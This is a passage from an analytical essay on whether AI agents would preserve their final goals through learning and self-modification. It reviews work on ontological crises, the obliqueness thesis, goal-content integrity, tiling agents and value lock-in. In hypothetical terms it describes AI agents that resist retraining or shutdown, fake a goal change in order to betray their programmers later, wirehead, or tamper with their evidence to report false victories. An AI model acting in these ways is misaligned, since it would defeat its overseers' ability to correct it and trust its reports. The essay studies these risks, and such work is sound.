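For example, an agent's old model might have two states, "clip" with a utility of 1 and "no clip" with a utility of 0. Its new model has three: intact clip, bent clip and loose wire. The intact clip maps to "clip" and the loose wire to "no clip". If the bent clip maps to "clip" with probability $p$, its utility is $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$. The agent will choose three bent clips over one intact clip if $p$ is 0.5, but not if $p$ is 0.3. Its behaviour therefore depends on $p$, which nobody chose when they gave it the goal.

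de Blanc gets such numbers from the way the two models behave. He requires that the map depend only on the structure of the models, whatever labels their states carry, and that nearly identical models get a nearly one-to-one map. He also adds a second map, $\psi$, from the old model back to the new one. To test the pair, the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what some action would do, and translates the answer back. A good pair of maps gives nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly, and the test has to work in the other direction too. The maps should also preserve what the agent expects to see. The best pair makes this total as small as possible:

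$$\sum_{x} \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

Here $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are the old and new models' tables of the probabilities that action $x$ takes the agent from one state to another. $A_0$ and $A_1$ are their tables of what the agent senses in each state. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they match.

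He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. de Blanc's program started from random maps, improved them step by step, and reached several different solutions. The best of ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second square, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square, which had no counterpart, almost evenly between the old second and third squares (0.503 and 0.496). The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, which is what most people would expect.

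The even split did no harm because the agent didn't care about the middle. Suppose instead that it had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. In a corridor of four, that square is also two steps from the right end, so both descriptions of the goal fit it. In a corridor of five, the square two steps from the right end is the middle one. De Blanc's map would give the second square from the left a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. Nothing in the agent's earlier experience settles whether that is right, since the agent had never needed to tell the two goals apart.

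The map measures how well one state can replace another in making predictions, but the agent then uses it to decide what things are worth. A bent clip might behave almost exactly like an intact one and still be worthless to a collector who wants only intact ones. Weighting movement more heavily than sensation, or measuring the mismatch differently, could also produce a different map, and so a different goal. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and would take too much computing for large ones.

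He also considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, as AIXI does, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent learns about physics. He rejects this because people building an agent care about what it does to the world. Still, it means that at least one kind of strange goal, maximizing a reward signal, can stay the same however much the agent's understanding of physics changes.

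### Tegmark's physics challenge

Some goals may have no equivalent in an AI's improved model of the world. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) considers two things that nearly any AI supposedly wants, to improve its model of the world and to preserve its goal, and he thinks they can conflict. Suppose people program a friendly AI to maximize the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and finds that there are no souls. Tegmark suspects that a goal such as maximizing the meaningfulness of human life could also turn out to refer to nothing.

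What the AI does next depends on how its goal works. If its utility function is simply undefined in a world without souls, its behaviour will depend on other details of its program. But the function might be perfectly well defined and count zero souls, in which case, as Yudkowsky pointed out in reply to Tegmark, the goal is stable. Suppose that the AI still gives a tiny probability $p$ to the existence of hidden souls, and that $S(A)$ is the number it would expect to save by action $A$ if they did exist. Then

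$$EU(A) = p \cdot S(A) + (1-p) \cdot 0$$

An AI can keep a goal even after learning that the thing it values almost certainly doesn't exist. However small $p$ is, the AI still chooses the action with the highest $S(A)$, so it keeps filling churches just as it would if it were certain that souls existed.

Tegmark's wider argument concerns how any final goal could be defined in a world made of particles. Strictly, a goal for the whole future of the universe would have to rank every possible arrangement of its particles, and there are more than a googolplex of these. Most contain no stars, planets or people, and nobody knows how good they are. It also isn't clear that time has an end at which to rank them. Tegmark lists some quantities that do seem definable in physical terms, including entropy, the computing capacity of the universe, and the share of matter in the form of some organism, such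 as humans or *E. coli*. He knows of no reason to think that maximizing any quantity of this kind would keep people alive.

If Tegmark is right, learning is most likely to undermine the goals that people would most like an AI to keep. "Maximize energy under my control" is more likely to stay well defined than "make human lives go well", so the resource agent's goal is more likely to survive learning than a benevolent AI's. This is a problem for friendly AI, as Tegmark says, but it is also a reason to think that some very strange goals would persist.

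Tegmark adds that people change their goals as they grow wiser, and that they use contraceptives to defeat the "goal" of their own genes. But Häggström suggests that people try out one life goal after another because they lack a clear view of what they want, and a superintelligence might have such a view. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex, not the goal of spreading their genes, and people who use contraceptives still have that desire. Contraception is therefore no evidence that an agent drops a goal once it understands where the goal came from.

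*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) reviews objections to Omohundro's and Bostrom's theory of AI goals, including Tegmark's challenge, self-referential contradictions, moral realism, and the messiness of human motives. Häggström judges the criticisms "far from conclusive", but thinks they call for some humility about predictions based on the theory. That seems fair to Tegmark's argument, which shows that a goal can become undefined but not how often this would happen.

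### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis (2024) holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. It rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis, which says that having a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it, and what Taylor calls diagonality, the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. In Taylor's view, agents don't divide cleanly into beliefs that thinking corrects and values that it leaves alone.

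She argues only briefly against full convergence. The standard ideals of rationality, she says, leave an agent free to choose its utility function and its starting beliefs about matters that no evidence could settle. Most of her arguments are against orthogonality.

One argument that an agent's values change as it becomes more intelligent starts from bounded rationality, the reasoning of agents with limited time and computing power. No real agent can calculate expected utilities exactly in a complicated world, and an unintelligent one may have preferences too disorderly for a utility function to describe. More intelligent agents have a reason to make their preferences consistent, because an agent with circular preferences will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, but less money. So the structure of an agent's values should change as it becomes more intelligent.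 This is persuasive, and it applies to an agent whose goals in one half of the week conflict with its goals in the other. But a paperclip maximizer has no such inconsistency to fix, because wanting paperclips is as orderly as wanting happiness.

Her next argument is that beliefs and values are partly interchangeable. Let $P(w)$ be the probability that an agent gives to a possible world $w$, and $U(a, w)$ the utility of taking action $a$ in that world. Now pick any positive number $f(w)$ for each world, multiply the probabilities by it and divide the utilities by it:

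$$P'(w) = \frac{f(w)\,P(w)}{Z}, \qquad U'(a,w) = \frac{U(a,w)}{f(w)}, \qquad Z = \sum_w f(w)\,P(w)$$

The new probabilities add up to 1, and the expected utility of an action becomes

$$\sum_w P'(w)\,U'(a,w) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

Since $Z$ is the same for every action, an agent with the new beliefs and values makes the same choices as the original. For example, one maximizer might think there is an even chance that an asteroid is rich in iron, and value every clip equally. Another might be two-thirds sure that the asteroid is rich, and value clips half as much if it is. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them. Yudkowsky's story of the aliens who buy paperclips replaces a strange desire with a strange belief in much the same way.

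Taylor reasons that intelligence clearly affects beliefs, so if some of an agent's beliefs could equally well be described as values, intelligence probably affects values too. She considers this argument weaker than the one from bounded rationality, and it has a gap. If the two maximizers see the same evidence and both update their probabilities in the standard way, the factors $f(w)$ cancel again and they keep making the same choices. The equivalence shows that behaviour doesn't reveal which parts of an agent are beliefs and which are values, but not that learning changes the agent's goals.

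Her third argument is about thinking rather than gathering evidence. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It runs a betting market among an ever-growing number of computer programs, and a theorem prover settles the bets. It is far too slow to use, but it is one of the best theories of how a limited reasoner should improve over time. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and the method may settle on almost any probability for those, so good reasoners needn't all agree. But nobody can tell in advance which ones these are, and their probabilities still shift as the market makes them consistent with everything else. If the agent's values were among the statements in the market, further thought would revise them too, but it would not lead every agent to the same answer.

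A designer could try to keep the values out of the market and let the agent think only about facts. Taylor replies that simple ways of separating values from facts tend to fail, because a powerful search for good predictions can turn up a sub-program with its own aims, which then takes over. This is a serious engineering problem for anyone trying to protect a particular goal, but it is less clear that it makes having such a goal impossible.

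Taylor's fourth argument is about ontological change. She argues that intelligence and goals can't be independent, because more intelligent agents have more realistic ontologies and express their utility functions in them. A change of ontology would be harmless if it only added detail, as when someone discovers that a room has a cupboard, but physics hasn't developed like that. Einstein's theory doesn't just add detail to Newton's, and matching the two involves some distortion, like laying the plan of one house over a house with different rooms. An agent could choose the translation with the least distortion, but it would need a measure of distortion, and Taylor thinks choosing one is more like having a preference than discovering a fact. She says she would change her mind if someone found a satisfactory method. De Blanc's corridor example doesn't provide one, though it shows that the distortion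 can be small.

Finally, Taylor argues that reflection reveals symmetries. Someone may think that having the same atoms makes her the same person over time, then learn that exchanging one atom for an identical one makes no difference, and stop caring whether she keeps the same atoms. Taylor observes that such conclusions are more popular among people who have thought hard about these questions, and she finds it hard to describe the change as only an update of beliefs. But people who enjoy this kind of reflection may already want their values to be consistent and impartial. The future-Tuesday agent could notice that Tuesdays are like other days and still be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, unless it also cared about treating like cases alike.

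### Friends and atoms

Most people have been through a small ontological crisis, when they learned at school that their friends consist of atoms. They went on liking their friends, because the word "friend" referred to particular people, whatever those people were made of. An agent could likewise care about whatever its old concept referred to, in which case it would only find out more about what it already valued by learning physics.

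This is the best answer to the argument from ontological change, but it works only if the old concept referred to something, which "soul" may not have done. The way the agent used the concept must also settle the new cases. Friendship as people have practised it doesn't settle the case of a perfect digital copy of a friend, for example, and thoughtful people disagree about it.

The 2016 Human Iterations essay *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* draws nearly the opposite lesson from human resilience. It argues that people survive these upheavals because they have no single, fixed utility function. A mind contains many partial perspectives, some of which cope with the new picture of the world, and it merges the ones that do. If this is the only way to survive, any AI that can do pioneering science must be open to value drift, and a rigid paperclip maximizer would get stuck before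 it became dangerous. But the success of one design doesn't rule out others, and de Blanc's small agent keeps its goal through a change of model by following a fixed procedure.

Appealing to old concepts helps some of the example agents much more than others. It helps the collector most, because the collector can define its goal by pointing to its thousand clips. It never needs a general definition of a paperclip, although it may have to decide whether a clip with a replaced loop is still one of the thousand. The maximizer still knows what a typical paperclip is but remains uncertain about borderline cases. Because it wants as many paperclips as possible, those cases could determine whether it fills space with office supplies or tiny loops of metal, but neither result leaves more room for people.

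The resource agent's goal would need little reinterpretation as it learned. Uranium was of little use until physicists understood fission, and the agent would add each newly useful resource like this to its list. The self-dulling agent might learn that intelligence is a collection of separate abilities and have to choose which to reduce, though reducing all of them would satisfy most readings of its goal. On Earth, the future-Tuesday agent could use an ordinary calendar except when flying across the International Date Line. On a long space voyage, it would have to decide whose calendar to use.

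The shutdown-indifferent agent is the troubling case, because people may be relying on its indifference. "Switched off" has a clear meaning for one program on one machine. But suppose the agent learns that it runs as thousands of copies, which people can pause, merge or restore from a backup. It might be indifferent to the end of a single copy but not to the deletion of them all, or indifferent to deletion but not to a slow alteration of its memory. The designers would want its indifference to cover all of these, but the agent's old concept doesn't guarantee that, just as the corridor of four squares didn't determine where to stand in a corridor of five.

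### Changing goals and improving them

Even if learning changes strange goals, the new goals needn't be kinder. Taylor says her thesis doesn't imply that superintelligences would be good. The Human Iterations essay predicts that an AI whose goal drifts will arrive at a different and possibly alien one before it becomes dangerous. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström accept that an AI's intelligence may influence its goals, and that AIs in strong competition might even converge on nearly the same ones. They say their analysis doesn't weaken the arguments about the risks of such systems.

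If a paperclip maximizer came to want a certain arrangement of iron nuclei instead, that would count against strong orthogonality, but the people it harmed would be no better off. Learning would bring a goal closer to human values only if the agent learned something that bears on what people want and also matters to the agent. Moral truths could do this if knowing them were enough to motivate it. Otherwise, the original goal must already depend on what people want. An agent that wants whatever its designers meant by "paperclip" will serve them better as it comes to understand them, because what it learns about people corrects its idea of the goal. An agent that wants objects of a certain shape can learn just as much about people, but it will use that knowledge to get more of those objects.

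## Would the agent keep its goal when it can rewrite itself?

Learning can change an agent's goal without the agent choosing the change, but an agent that rewrites itself uses its current goal to decide what to change. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that nearly all advanced systems would therefore protect their utility functions. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it. Bostrom later made much the same argument under the name "goal-content integrity".

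### The argument for keeping a goal

The argument has five premises.

1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future, and it ranks its options by how well they would achieve that goal.
2. Changing the goal is one of its options.
3. A later version of the agent will work for whatever goal it then has.
4. The present goal will do better if the later version works for it than if the later version works for something else.
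5. The agent knows all this.

If they are all true, the agent will choose to keep its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects to make a million paperclips if it leaves itself alone, but a million stamps and only ten paperclips if it rewrites itself to want stamps. It judges the rewrite by its current goal, which values only paperclips, so it compares 1,000,000 with 10 and refuses.

The paperclip maximizer would also reject a milder change. If the new goal gave stamps a tenth of the agent's effort, the maximizer would expect 900,000 paperclips, still fewer than if it kept its current goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's organisation Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess robot that resists learning to care about checkers because it would then play less chess.

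The argument covers only final goals. A maximizer will give up its instrumental goal of buying steel if it finds a cheaper metal. The strength of the argument also depends on how much the later version will control. If the collector could seal its thousand paperclips in a vault that never needed guarding, changing its goal would not set back its current one, so it would have no reason to make or avoid the change.

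Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping a goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. For example, an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible would expect a million of them if it were about to be deleted and replaced by an exact copy, but only ten if it were going to survive and want stamps instead. People find this odd because survival is usually one of their own final goals.

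### Three ways of judging the future

Premises 1 and 5 look innocent, but an agent could easily fail to satisfy them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically what happens if it does. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. Each step yields a utility $u_k$ between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less:

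$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} u_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent can get at most 100. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. The agents differ in which utility function they use to score the future and whose behaviour they expect in that future.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Predicts the actions of | Attitude to rewriting its goal |
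|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or future policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | Avoids harmful rewrites |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent uses the bug because every later position will then score 1, won or lost, giving it the maximum total of 100. After that, it may care only about staying in operation to keep receiving its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not care whether anyone switches it off. They leave open which is more likely.

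The ignorant agent expects to keep playing the same moves whatever it does to its own program. It has no reason to use the bug or to avoid it, so it may damage itself by accident. Self-modification in this broad sense includes accidents such as a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its computer.

The realistic agent predicts that if it rated every position as perfect, it would have no reason to try to win. It judges that future by its current goal, so it doesn't exploit the bug.

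The main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is the best possible by its original utility function, then every policy it later adopts will do equally well by that function. To see why, suppose that at some step the agent chose a successor policy that would sometimes act worse. It could have scored higher by taking the same action in the world and keeping its original policy, so its choice wasn't the best possible, which contradicts the assumption. The agent may still rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but only in ways that don't lower its utility.

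Everitt and colleagues admit it is "nearly tautological" that such an agent does well by its original goal. The comparison with the other two agents is more informative, because it shows that intelligence alone doesn't protect a goal. The agent must also foresee what a rewrite would do and judge the result by its current goal.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time. This exaggerates the agent's abilities but makes the result stronger, since a weaker agent has fewer chances to go wrong. The agent is also assumed to know what each modification will do, to choose perfectly, and to be the only one modifying itself. Finally, the theorem assumes that nothing the agent observes depends on how it has modified itself, so nobody can read its goals and treat it differently because of them. The theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with its evidence.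 A realistic chess player would keep its utility function but might reprogram the board to report victories.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, deny that cases like the hedonistic agent are counterexamples to goal preservation. If a machine stops making paperclips and raises the number in its own progress counter, they say, its goal was a high number all along, and people were wrong to think it was paperclips. This defends the argument for goal preservation but makes it less useful for prediction. The argument predicts very different futures for the two goals, and someone watching a busy paperclip factory can't tell which one the machine in charge has.

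A realistic agent may also protect a goal too early. Suppose designers build a machine whose utility function changes as it learns what they mean by "paperclip". The machine always judges the future by its current function, so it has a reason to stop the learning and keep its first rough guess. The designers can avoid this by giving it, from the start, the goal of making whatever they mean by "paperclip".

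### Reasons to change a goal

Everitt and colleagues assume that the outside world doesn't react to an agent's goals. If others can see those goals, the agent may be worse off keeping them. Bostrom points out that an agent might change its goals to make a good impression, or because others have preferences about what it wants. In examples from Self-Aware Systems, a very poor system takes money to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system avoids destruction by accepting new goals that preserve some of its old ones.

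Häggström describes a case in which a paperclip maximizer gives up its own goal. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the maximizer, reads its source code, and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximizer obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Obeying leads to far more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites itself.

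The agent reasons about how to get more paperclips until it stops wanting them. Premise 4 is false in this case, because abandoning the goal leads to more paperclips than keeping it. Many paperclips are still made when no one values them, so a goal's results can outlast the goal.

Whether the ultimatum works depends on how the maximizer makes decisions. According to Häggström, it works on an agent that follows causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would cause, or evidential decision theory, which ranks them by what they would be evidence for. It seems to fail on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a newer and disputed theory designed partly to resist blackmail. If the stronger AI can predict that the maximizer will refuse, it gains nothing by making the threat.

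Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue that cases where an agent would change its own goal could be common among AIs that have to deal with others. Most of these cases would arise under three conditions: the agent expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal. In their story, a paperclip maximizer of about human intelligence realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites itself to care about them as much as about paperclips.

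A paperclip maximizer could have good reason to change its own goal. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that it has a 1 percent chance of staying switched on if it keeps its goal, and would then make a million paperclips. Its expected output is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. If it really comes to care about the programmers too, it has a 90 percent chance of staying on, but will make only 400,000 because it divides its efforts. Its expected output is then 0.9 × 400,000 = 360,000, so it would choose to change its goal.

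The AI would do better still if it could fake the change, keep its old goal and betray the programmers later. It would therefore give up the old goal only if the programmers could check that the change was real. In the story, the AI makes its own code easier to read so that they can. It then protects the new goal as it had protected the old one, by searching itself for any hidden program, left by its former self, that would turn it back into a paperclip maximizer. By then it gives a third of its concern to paperclips, a third to its programmers and a third to humanity, so people might find it merely eccentric.

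The paper's title is a little misleading, because the story doesn't show that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is impossible. Miller and colleagues added "Strong" to the title of the published version. They use "strong orthogonality" to mean that an agent with any level of intelligence can have more or less any goal in *every* environment, which is a different claim from the one Arbital calls strong. They accept the weaker claim that each of these combinations of goal and intelligence is possible in some environment. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would be in such an environment, since it wouldn't need to please anyone.

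Some exceptions don't involve other agents. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals. Bostrom imagines one that wants to become the kind of agent that acts from compassion, which it can do only by changing its goals. An agent with a conditional goal, by contrast, can change what it pursues while keeping the same goal. For example, an agent might want paperclips if some unproved conjecture is true and stamps if it is false. If it finds a proof and starts making paperclips, its goal hasn't changed, because it has only learned which half applies.

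The agent might then delete the half about stamps to save memory, which is Bostrom's remaining exception. A paperclip maximizer's utility function might include a clause about paperclips made of antimatter. If storing the clause uses resources that could make five paperclips, and the clause has a one-in-a-million chance of yielding a million extra paperclips, keeping it gains only one paperclip on average, so the maximizer should delete it. The agent changes its goal only where it expects the change not to matter, though it may be wrong.

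### From useful to likely

The exceptions describe agents for which keeping a goal isn't useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, repeats his earlier point that agents won't necessarily do something even when it is useful. More money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for AI catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit": that a wide range of agents would pursue useful things such as power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

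Thorstad's point is about power, but it also applies to goals. An AI that wants to make paperclips and also wants to be honest might see that its programmers are about to retrain it, work out how to deceive them, and decide not to because its reason to be honest is stronger than its reason to keep its goal. A paperclip maximizer has no competing reasons. So the objection gives us reason to think the AIs people build are less likely to behave like a maximizer, but it doesn't show that a maximizer would give up its goal.

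He also doubts that training will produce goals wrong enough to be dangerous. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To show that capable systems understand more than their literal instructions, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It declined to give everyone tumours for research. This is weak evidence about what a system would do, because the amoral professor of ethics would give the same answer.

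An agent usually has to do much less to keep its goal than to take over the world. Thorstad would have to do something wrong to rob a bank, but an agent with access to its own code can keep its goal by leaving the code alone. Scruples would hold it back only if others wanted to change its goal and it had to deceive or fight them to prevent that. His objection is therefore stronger against the prediction that AIs will resist correction than against the prediction that they won't rewrite their own goals.

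### Trusting a successor

An agent may want to keep its goal and still not know how. If it builds a smarter successor, it can't work out everything the successor will do, or it would already be that smart, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) studies agents that approve building agents very like themselves, goals included, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The paper finds that the most straightforward way to describe such an agent in formal logic runs into a problem called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

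Suppose a paperclip maximizer uses a formal system $T$, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, and acts only if $T$ proves that the act is good for paperclips. It is considering a successor that would follow the same rule with the same system.

1. The maximizer can't check each of the successor's future acts, so it needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an act good, the act really is good.
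2. The successor's proofs are proofs in $T$. So $T$ itself would have to prove, for every act, "if $T$ proves that this act is good, then it is good."
3. That sounds harmless, but Löb's theorem says that a system of this kind can prove "if I can prove it, it is true" only about statements it can already prove. In symbols, with $\Box_T\,\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$",

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box_T\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

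4. If $T$ gave the guarantee for every act, it would therefore prove that every act is good, including melting down all the paperclips. A system that proves this is useless for making decisions.

So the maximizer can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can approve one that uses a weaker system, if $T$ is strong enough to prove that the weaker system is reliable. But that successor can only approve one with a still weaker system, so each machine can prove less than the one before it, even though the machines were supposed to become more capable. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, describes this as a problem of trust, because the first agent must prove that whatever its successors conclude will be true.

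The obstacle is a greater threat to the agent's improvement than to its goal. An agent that insisted on proof that a rewrite would preserve its goal would stay as it was, still wanting paperclips, and would fall behind any rival that took more risks. It could keep improving if it accepted less than proof, but each rewrite would then carry some risk of losing its goal.

Later work has made the problem look less severe. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, showed that certain agents that rely on proofs can approve successors like themselves if they can prove some convenient facts about their environment. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch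 basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. A real AI would almost certainly reason with probabilities, so the obstacle probably wouldn't stop it from keeping its goal. But it would still have to take into account any remaining doubt about its successor, even a doubt as small as 0.1 percent.

### How small errors add up

The theorem about realistic agents assumed perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed that assumption. Their agent can fall short of the best possible plan by a small amount $\varepsilon$, as it measures things at the start. By step $t$, the utility it can still expect may have fallen short by as much as

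$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the loss is zero, as in the earlier theorem. Otherwise, the possible loss grows exponentially over time until it reaches its maximum. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum is 100, and the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.5 at step 501, and 100 by about step 918.

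The growth comes from discounting. For example, an agent could plan to make paperclips for 917 steps and then turn into a machine that never makes another. Measured at that point, all the utility from then on is worth up to 100. At the start, the agent multiplies it by $0.99^{917}$, which makes it worth just under 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 could therefore adopt this plan and judge that it had lost almost nothing, even though it would give up nearly all the paperclips it could have made in the long run.

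If the agent instead chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function or wrong beliefs, the possible loss doesn't grow with time, because the agent never makes itself worse as it observes more. The loss can still be large. With the same discount factor, a utility function that is off by 0.01 at each step can lead to a loss of up to 2 out of 100. For beliefs that are off by 0.01 at each step, the upper limit is about 99.5, and Tětek and colleagues show that the worst case is at least half of that.

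These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody outside corrects it. Their result also doesn't show which way an agent would drift, so a benevolent AI could lose its benevolence as easily as a paperclip maximizer could lose its interest in paperclips.

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of the typical case. If an agent has a chance $p$ of losing its goal at each redesign, and the redesigns are independent, the chance that it still has the goal after $n$ of them is

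$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

| Chance of loss at each redesign | Still has its goal after 100 redesigns | After 10,000 redesigns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99% |

A 99 percent chance of keeping its goal at each redesign is far too low for an agent that redesigns itself every day. To have a 99 percent chance of keeping that goal through a million redesigns, the agent would need to reduce the risk of losing it to about one in a hundred million per redesign.

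The risk probably wouldn't stay constant, though. If an agent got better at checking its successors, so that a 1 percent risk halved at each redesign, the risks would add up to only about 2 percent, and the agent would have a 98 percent chance of keeping its goal forever. The redesigns also wouldn't be independent. A checking method that missed one kind of flaw would miss it again at the next redesign, and successors can inherit flaws. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports such inheritance in present systems that revise themselves. So whether a goal lasts depends less on the first few redesigns than on whether the agent gets better at protecting it faster than the redesigns accumulate.

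### Copies, resets and votes

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It claims only that preserving values for that long is feasible, and discusses only briefly whether anyone would want to do it.

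Finnveden and colleagues base part of their case on how well computers can store information. Human values change as they pass from one generation to the next, and written documents leave a lot out. A computer could store an entire mind, which people or other machines could consult about cases nobody had foreseen. Digital error correction keeps extra information alongside the data so that a machine can find and repair any corrupted part. Finnveden and colleagues think this would make errors extremely unlikely even over billions of years. With copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

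Storing a mind perfectly doesn't stop it from changing while it runs. An AI has to learn about the world, and if its values are spread through its habits of thought, as human values seem to be, new experience might shift them. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask what to do. The institution could frequently reset the AIs that do routine work. For jobs that need long experience, it could have other AIs supervise the AI doing the work and test it repeatedly.

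It could also take votes. Suppose each of five copies has a 1 percent chance of having drifted, independently of the others. At least three must drift to change the result, and the chance of that is

$$10(0.01)^3(0.99)^2 + 5(0.01)^4(0.99) + (0.01)^5 \approx 0.00001$$

A committee of five fairly reliable copies would therefore have about one chance in 100,000 of going wrong. This calculation fails if the copies' goals drift for the same reason. If they all read the same persuasive argument against paperclips, a vote would only confirm that the argument was persuasive. Giving the copies different information would help with such accidents, but not if every well-informed copy came to the same conclusion.

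Several conditions have to hold. Someone must first solve the problem of giving an AI the intended values, which Finnveden and colleagues suspect is possible with enough time and effort. The institution also needs military and economic dominance that nobody can challenge, as a singleton would have, so that it can stop others from building a rival. Even then, a more powerful alien civilization could overthrow it, and it would eventually run out of usable resources. Given all the safeguards, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate unwanted internal drift.

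A paperclip maximizer could use the same methods, but it would also first need to know how to give a machine chosen values. Without that knowledge, it could make exact copies of itself but couldn't be sure that a redesigned successor would want paperclips. The knowledge that would let people build a reliably friendly AI would therefore also help an AI with strange goals keep them.

Ontological crises are harder to deal with, because an exact copy of the word "paperclip" doesn't settle whether a loop of metal 20 nanometres long counts as one. A reset mind could answer only after learning the physics that raised the question, and its answer might depend on how it learned that physics. Finnveden and colleagues accept that some dilemmas might have no clear answer by the original values. They also accept that if all minds free to do philosophy eventually agree, as some moral realists expect, their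 own claim would hold only for institutions that refuse some inquiries.

A sufficiently cautious institution could forbid any line of thought that threatened its values. In the extreme case, it could stop technological progress altogether, but if it stopped too soon, it might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. A paperclip maximizer could give up moral philosophy and still make just as many paperclips, but it needs physics to reach more iron. The collector, which has all the paperclips it wants, could get by while learning almost nothing new.

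## What do experiments on present AI systems show?

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers can test large language models, and the results bear on the theory indirectly. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its prompt, the text it reads before it answers. Most of the experiments change only the prompt, which is more like giving an employee a new handbook than changing her character. Many also measure what a model writes about its values, which may not match how it behaves. The theoretical arguments concern an agent that has a final goal and foresees what a rewrite would do to it, and it isn't settled whether present models have final goals.

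### Do language models have values that could persist?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in 23 models by asking which of two outcomes each model would prefer. The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot, and the models had to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question in both orders, since a model may favour the first option, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

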